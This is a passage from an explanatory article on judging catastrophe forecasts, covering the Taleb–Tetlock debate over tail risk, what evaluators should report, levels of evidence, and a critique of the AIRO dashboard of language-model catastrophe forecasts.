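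They see the two programmes as complementary. Forecasters try to separate real threats from false ones, while policymakers decide how many false alarms they will accept to avoid missing a threat. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with approximate figures for ordinary forecasters and superforecasters:

| Share of real threats caught | False-alarm rate, ordinary forecasters | False-alarm rate, superforecasters |
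|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 16% |
| 84% | 67% | 50% |

A policymaker who follows Taleb would choose the second row, or an even more cautious one, and would still benefit from better forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues also argue that precaution depends on unstated probabilities. Without some judgement of likelihood, anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

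Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining the estimated probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. It would if the threshold for choosing some option lay between the two numbers. Tetlock and colleagues give a more favourable example, in which a president raises his or her estimate of the probability of a 2020 pandemic from 1% to 10% after intelligence briefings in the fall of 2019.

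Both sides cite *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013), which distinguishes yes-or-no payoffs from those that vary in size. Tetlock now takes the paper to mean that the two approaches complement each other, while Taleb takes it to mean that they don't for heavy-tailed losses.

Taleb and colleagues have the better argument about expected losses. Their formula sums the probabilities of exceeding every threshold, so a ladder of yes-or-no questions can approximate part of it, but the highest thresholds matter most. In the earlier conflict ladder, the forecasts for 10 to 10,000 deaths contribute about 20 expected deaths per country-month. If the probability of exceeding a toll falls in inverse proportion to the toll above 10,000 (*α* = 1), tolls from there up to a population of 50 million contribute about 43 more, and no outcome tested that part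 of the forecast.

Tetlock and colleagues are right that this doesn't remove the need for a probability. Even with a threshold of 0.028%, someone has to judge whether the risk is 0.1% or 0.001%. They also concede that their methods may help less and less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows at what point they stop helping. The tail index is also hard to estimate. With 100 independent losses above the threshold, an estimate of 1.16 would have a 95% interval of about 0.93 to 1.39, so the multiplier could be anything from 3.6 to infinity.

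A calibrated probability is therefore enough to guide the decision when a contract or physical limit fixes the loss. When the loss is open-ended, the evaluator should also test forecasts at several high thresholds, as Merrill and colleagues recommend, and show how the decision changes with the tail index.

### What to report

Readers need enough information to redo the calculation with their own threshold. The table lists the main items for the 400-question record, with invented details where earlier examples gave none.

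| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Questions asked and dropped | 412 asked; 12 dropped, whatever their outcome, because their data source closed |
| Events observed | 9, against 4 implied; 5 wars, 2 epidemics, 2 industrial accidents, no cyberattacks |
| Clusters | 20 clusters of 20; effective sample size 138 if the correlation is 0.1 |
| Reference forecast | Historical base rate of 2%; mean logarithmic score −0.108, against −0.113 for the model |
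| Calibration ratio | 2.25; interval 1.03 to 4.27 if independent, about 0.7 to 6.8 if clustered |
| Results under two priors | 2.0 with a shape and rate of 1; 1.6 with a shape and rate of 4 |
| Lowest probability tested | 1% |

The two priors lead to different decisions about the safeguard. The corrected probability is 0.20% under the weaker prior, which is the break-even point, and 0.16% under the stronger prior, which is too low to justify buying the safeguard.

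The last item needs a rule because a test can include forecasts of 0.01% without providing useful evidence about them. One rule is to require enough implied events to detect an error of a given size. As calculated earlier, detecting a tenfold understatement takes about half an implied event, and detecting a threefold one takes about four. By this rule, the lowest probability tested on the conflict ladder was 0.4% for tenfold understatements and 2% for threefold ones, without allowing for clustering.

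### How strong a claim to make

The same model can deserve different levels of trust for different forecasts, so the evaluator should label each forecast separately.

| Level | Evidence required | Example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at this probability level | Enough similar questions have resolved at about the same stated probability | "Events that the model put at 1% happened about 2% of the time, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.8%." |
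| Extrapolated | The resolved questions differ in probability, severity or subject, and the evaluator states the assumption that connects them | "If the model's error is the same at 0.1% as at 1%, the risk is about 0.2%, but no forecasts that low have been tested." |
| Not measured | No relevant questions have resolved | "The model puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%, and no outcomes show whether this is accurate." |

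The forecast behind the safeguard decision is extrapolated. A buyer can use it, but should repeat the calculation with other slopes to see whether the decision changes. For a forecast at the lowest level, the model's reasons may be worth reading, but the buyer shouldn't rely on the number to decide whether to buy a safeguard.

Agreement between models doesn't justify relying more on a forecast when making a decision, because it doesn't test the forecast against an actual outcome. For example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did, and that 221 of the 241 models usually named loss of control over AI as the main cause.

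### Judging published reports

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) observes that calibration has received little attention in evaluation or training compared with capabilities. Some published results still bear on risk. In *Scalable Delphi*, language models used other agents' results to predict how often AI agents would succeed on cybersecurity benchmarks, with an expected calibration error of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. This tests the forecasts only for benchmark success rates, so applying the result to real attacks is extrapolation. Even an error of 1.6 points is too large to show whether a model can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk.

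The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) is a more ambitious project, a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced it in September. AIRO takes the median forecast of four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models search the web themselves, give a short rationale with each probability, and repeat the process every week.

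A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The expert figures come from a similar question the institute asked a panel in May and June.

| Horizon | AI-caused catastrophe, models | AI-caused catastrophe, experts | Any catastrophe, models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | | 0.04% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% |
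| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% |

AIRO does well on several items in the list, since it defines the event, names the models, dates the forecasts and provides a human reference forecast. But it has no outcomes for calculating a calibration ratio for catastrophes. The shortest horizon is six months, so none of the launch forecasts can resolve "no" before March 2027. Weekly updates won't add much evidence, because the forecasts overlap and one catastrophe would decide many of them at once. At a forecast probability of 0.01% a year, the implied number of events would take 5,000 years to reach one half.

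For 2050, the four models' forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe run from 1.5% to 7.5%. This range shows how much they disagree and can't replace an interval based on outcomes. The experts' forecasts are a useful comparison, but nobody can score those yet either, and the models may have found them online.

The institute's post cites the models' ForecastBench results as a reason to trust them, but that benchmark's questions don't test forecasts of 0.01%. AIRO's catastrophe forecasts count as not measured on the scale above.

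The forecasts can still be checked for consistency. Subtracting the median forecast for AI-caused catastrophes from the median for all catastrophes leaves about 0.03% for other causes in the first year and 0.63% by the end of 2030. The yearly risk from causes such as pandemics and nuclear war would have to average about 0.18% after the first year, six times the first-year risk. Subtracting medians is only approximate, and such a rise may be justified, but an evaluator should ask the models to explain it. The 12-month forecasts may instead be too low.

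AIRO also estimates how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. When each model assumed progress at its own 75th percentile, the forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That factor needs separate testing because it comes from conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the institute had found models significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, and that it was working on a new benchmark for conditional questions.

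Some decisions could stay the same despite this uncertainty. A safeguard that is worth its cost if the risk by 2030 is above 0.2% would be worth buying at either the models' estimate of 0.47% or the experts' 0.3%, but that conclusion would be wrong if both estimates were more than about 2.4 times too high. AIRO's forecasts of smaller harms, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, offer the best chance of finding out whether the estimates are too high, because events of that size are more likely to happen while someone is still tracking the forecasts.
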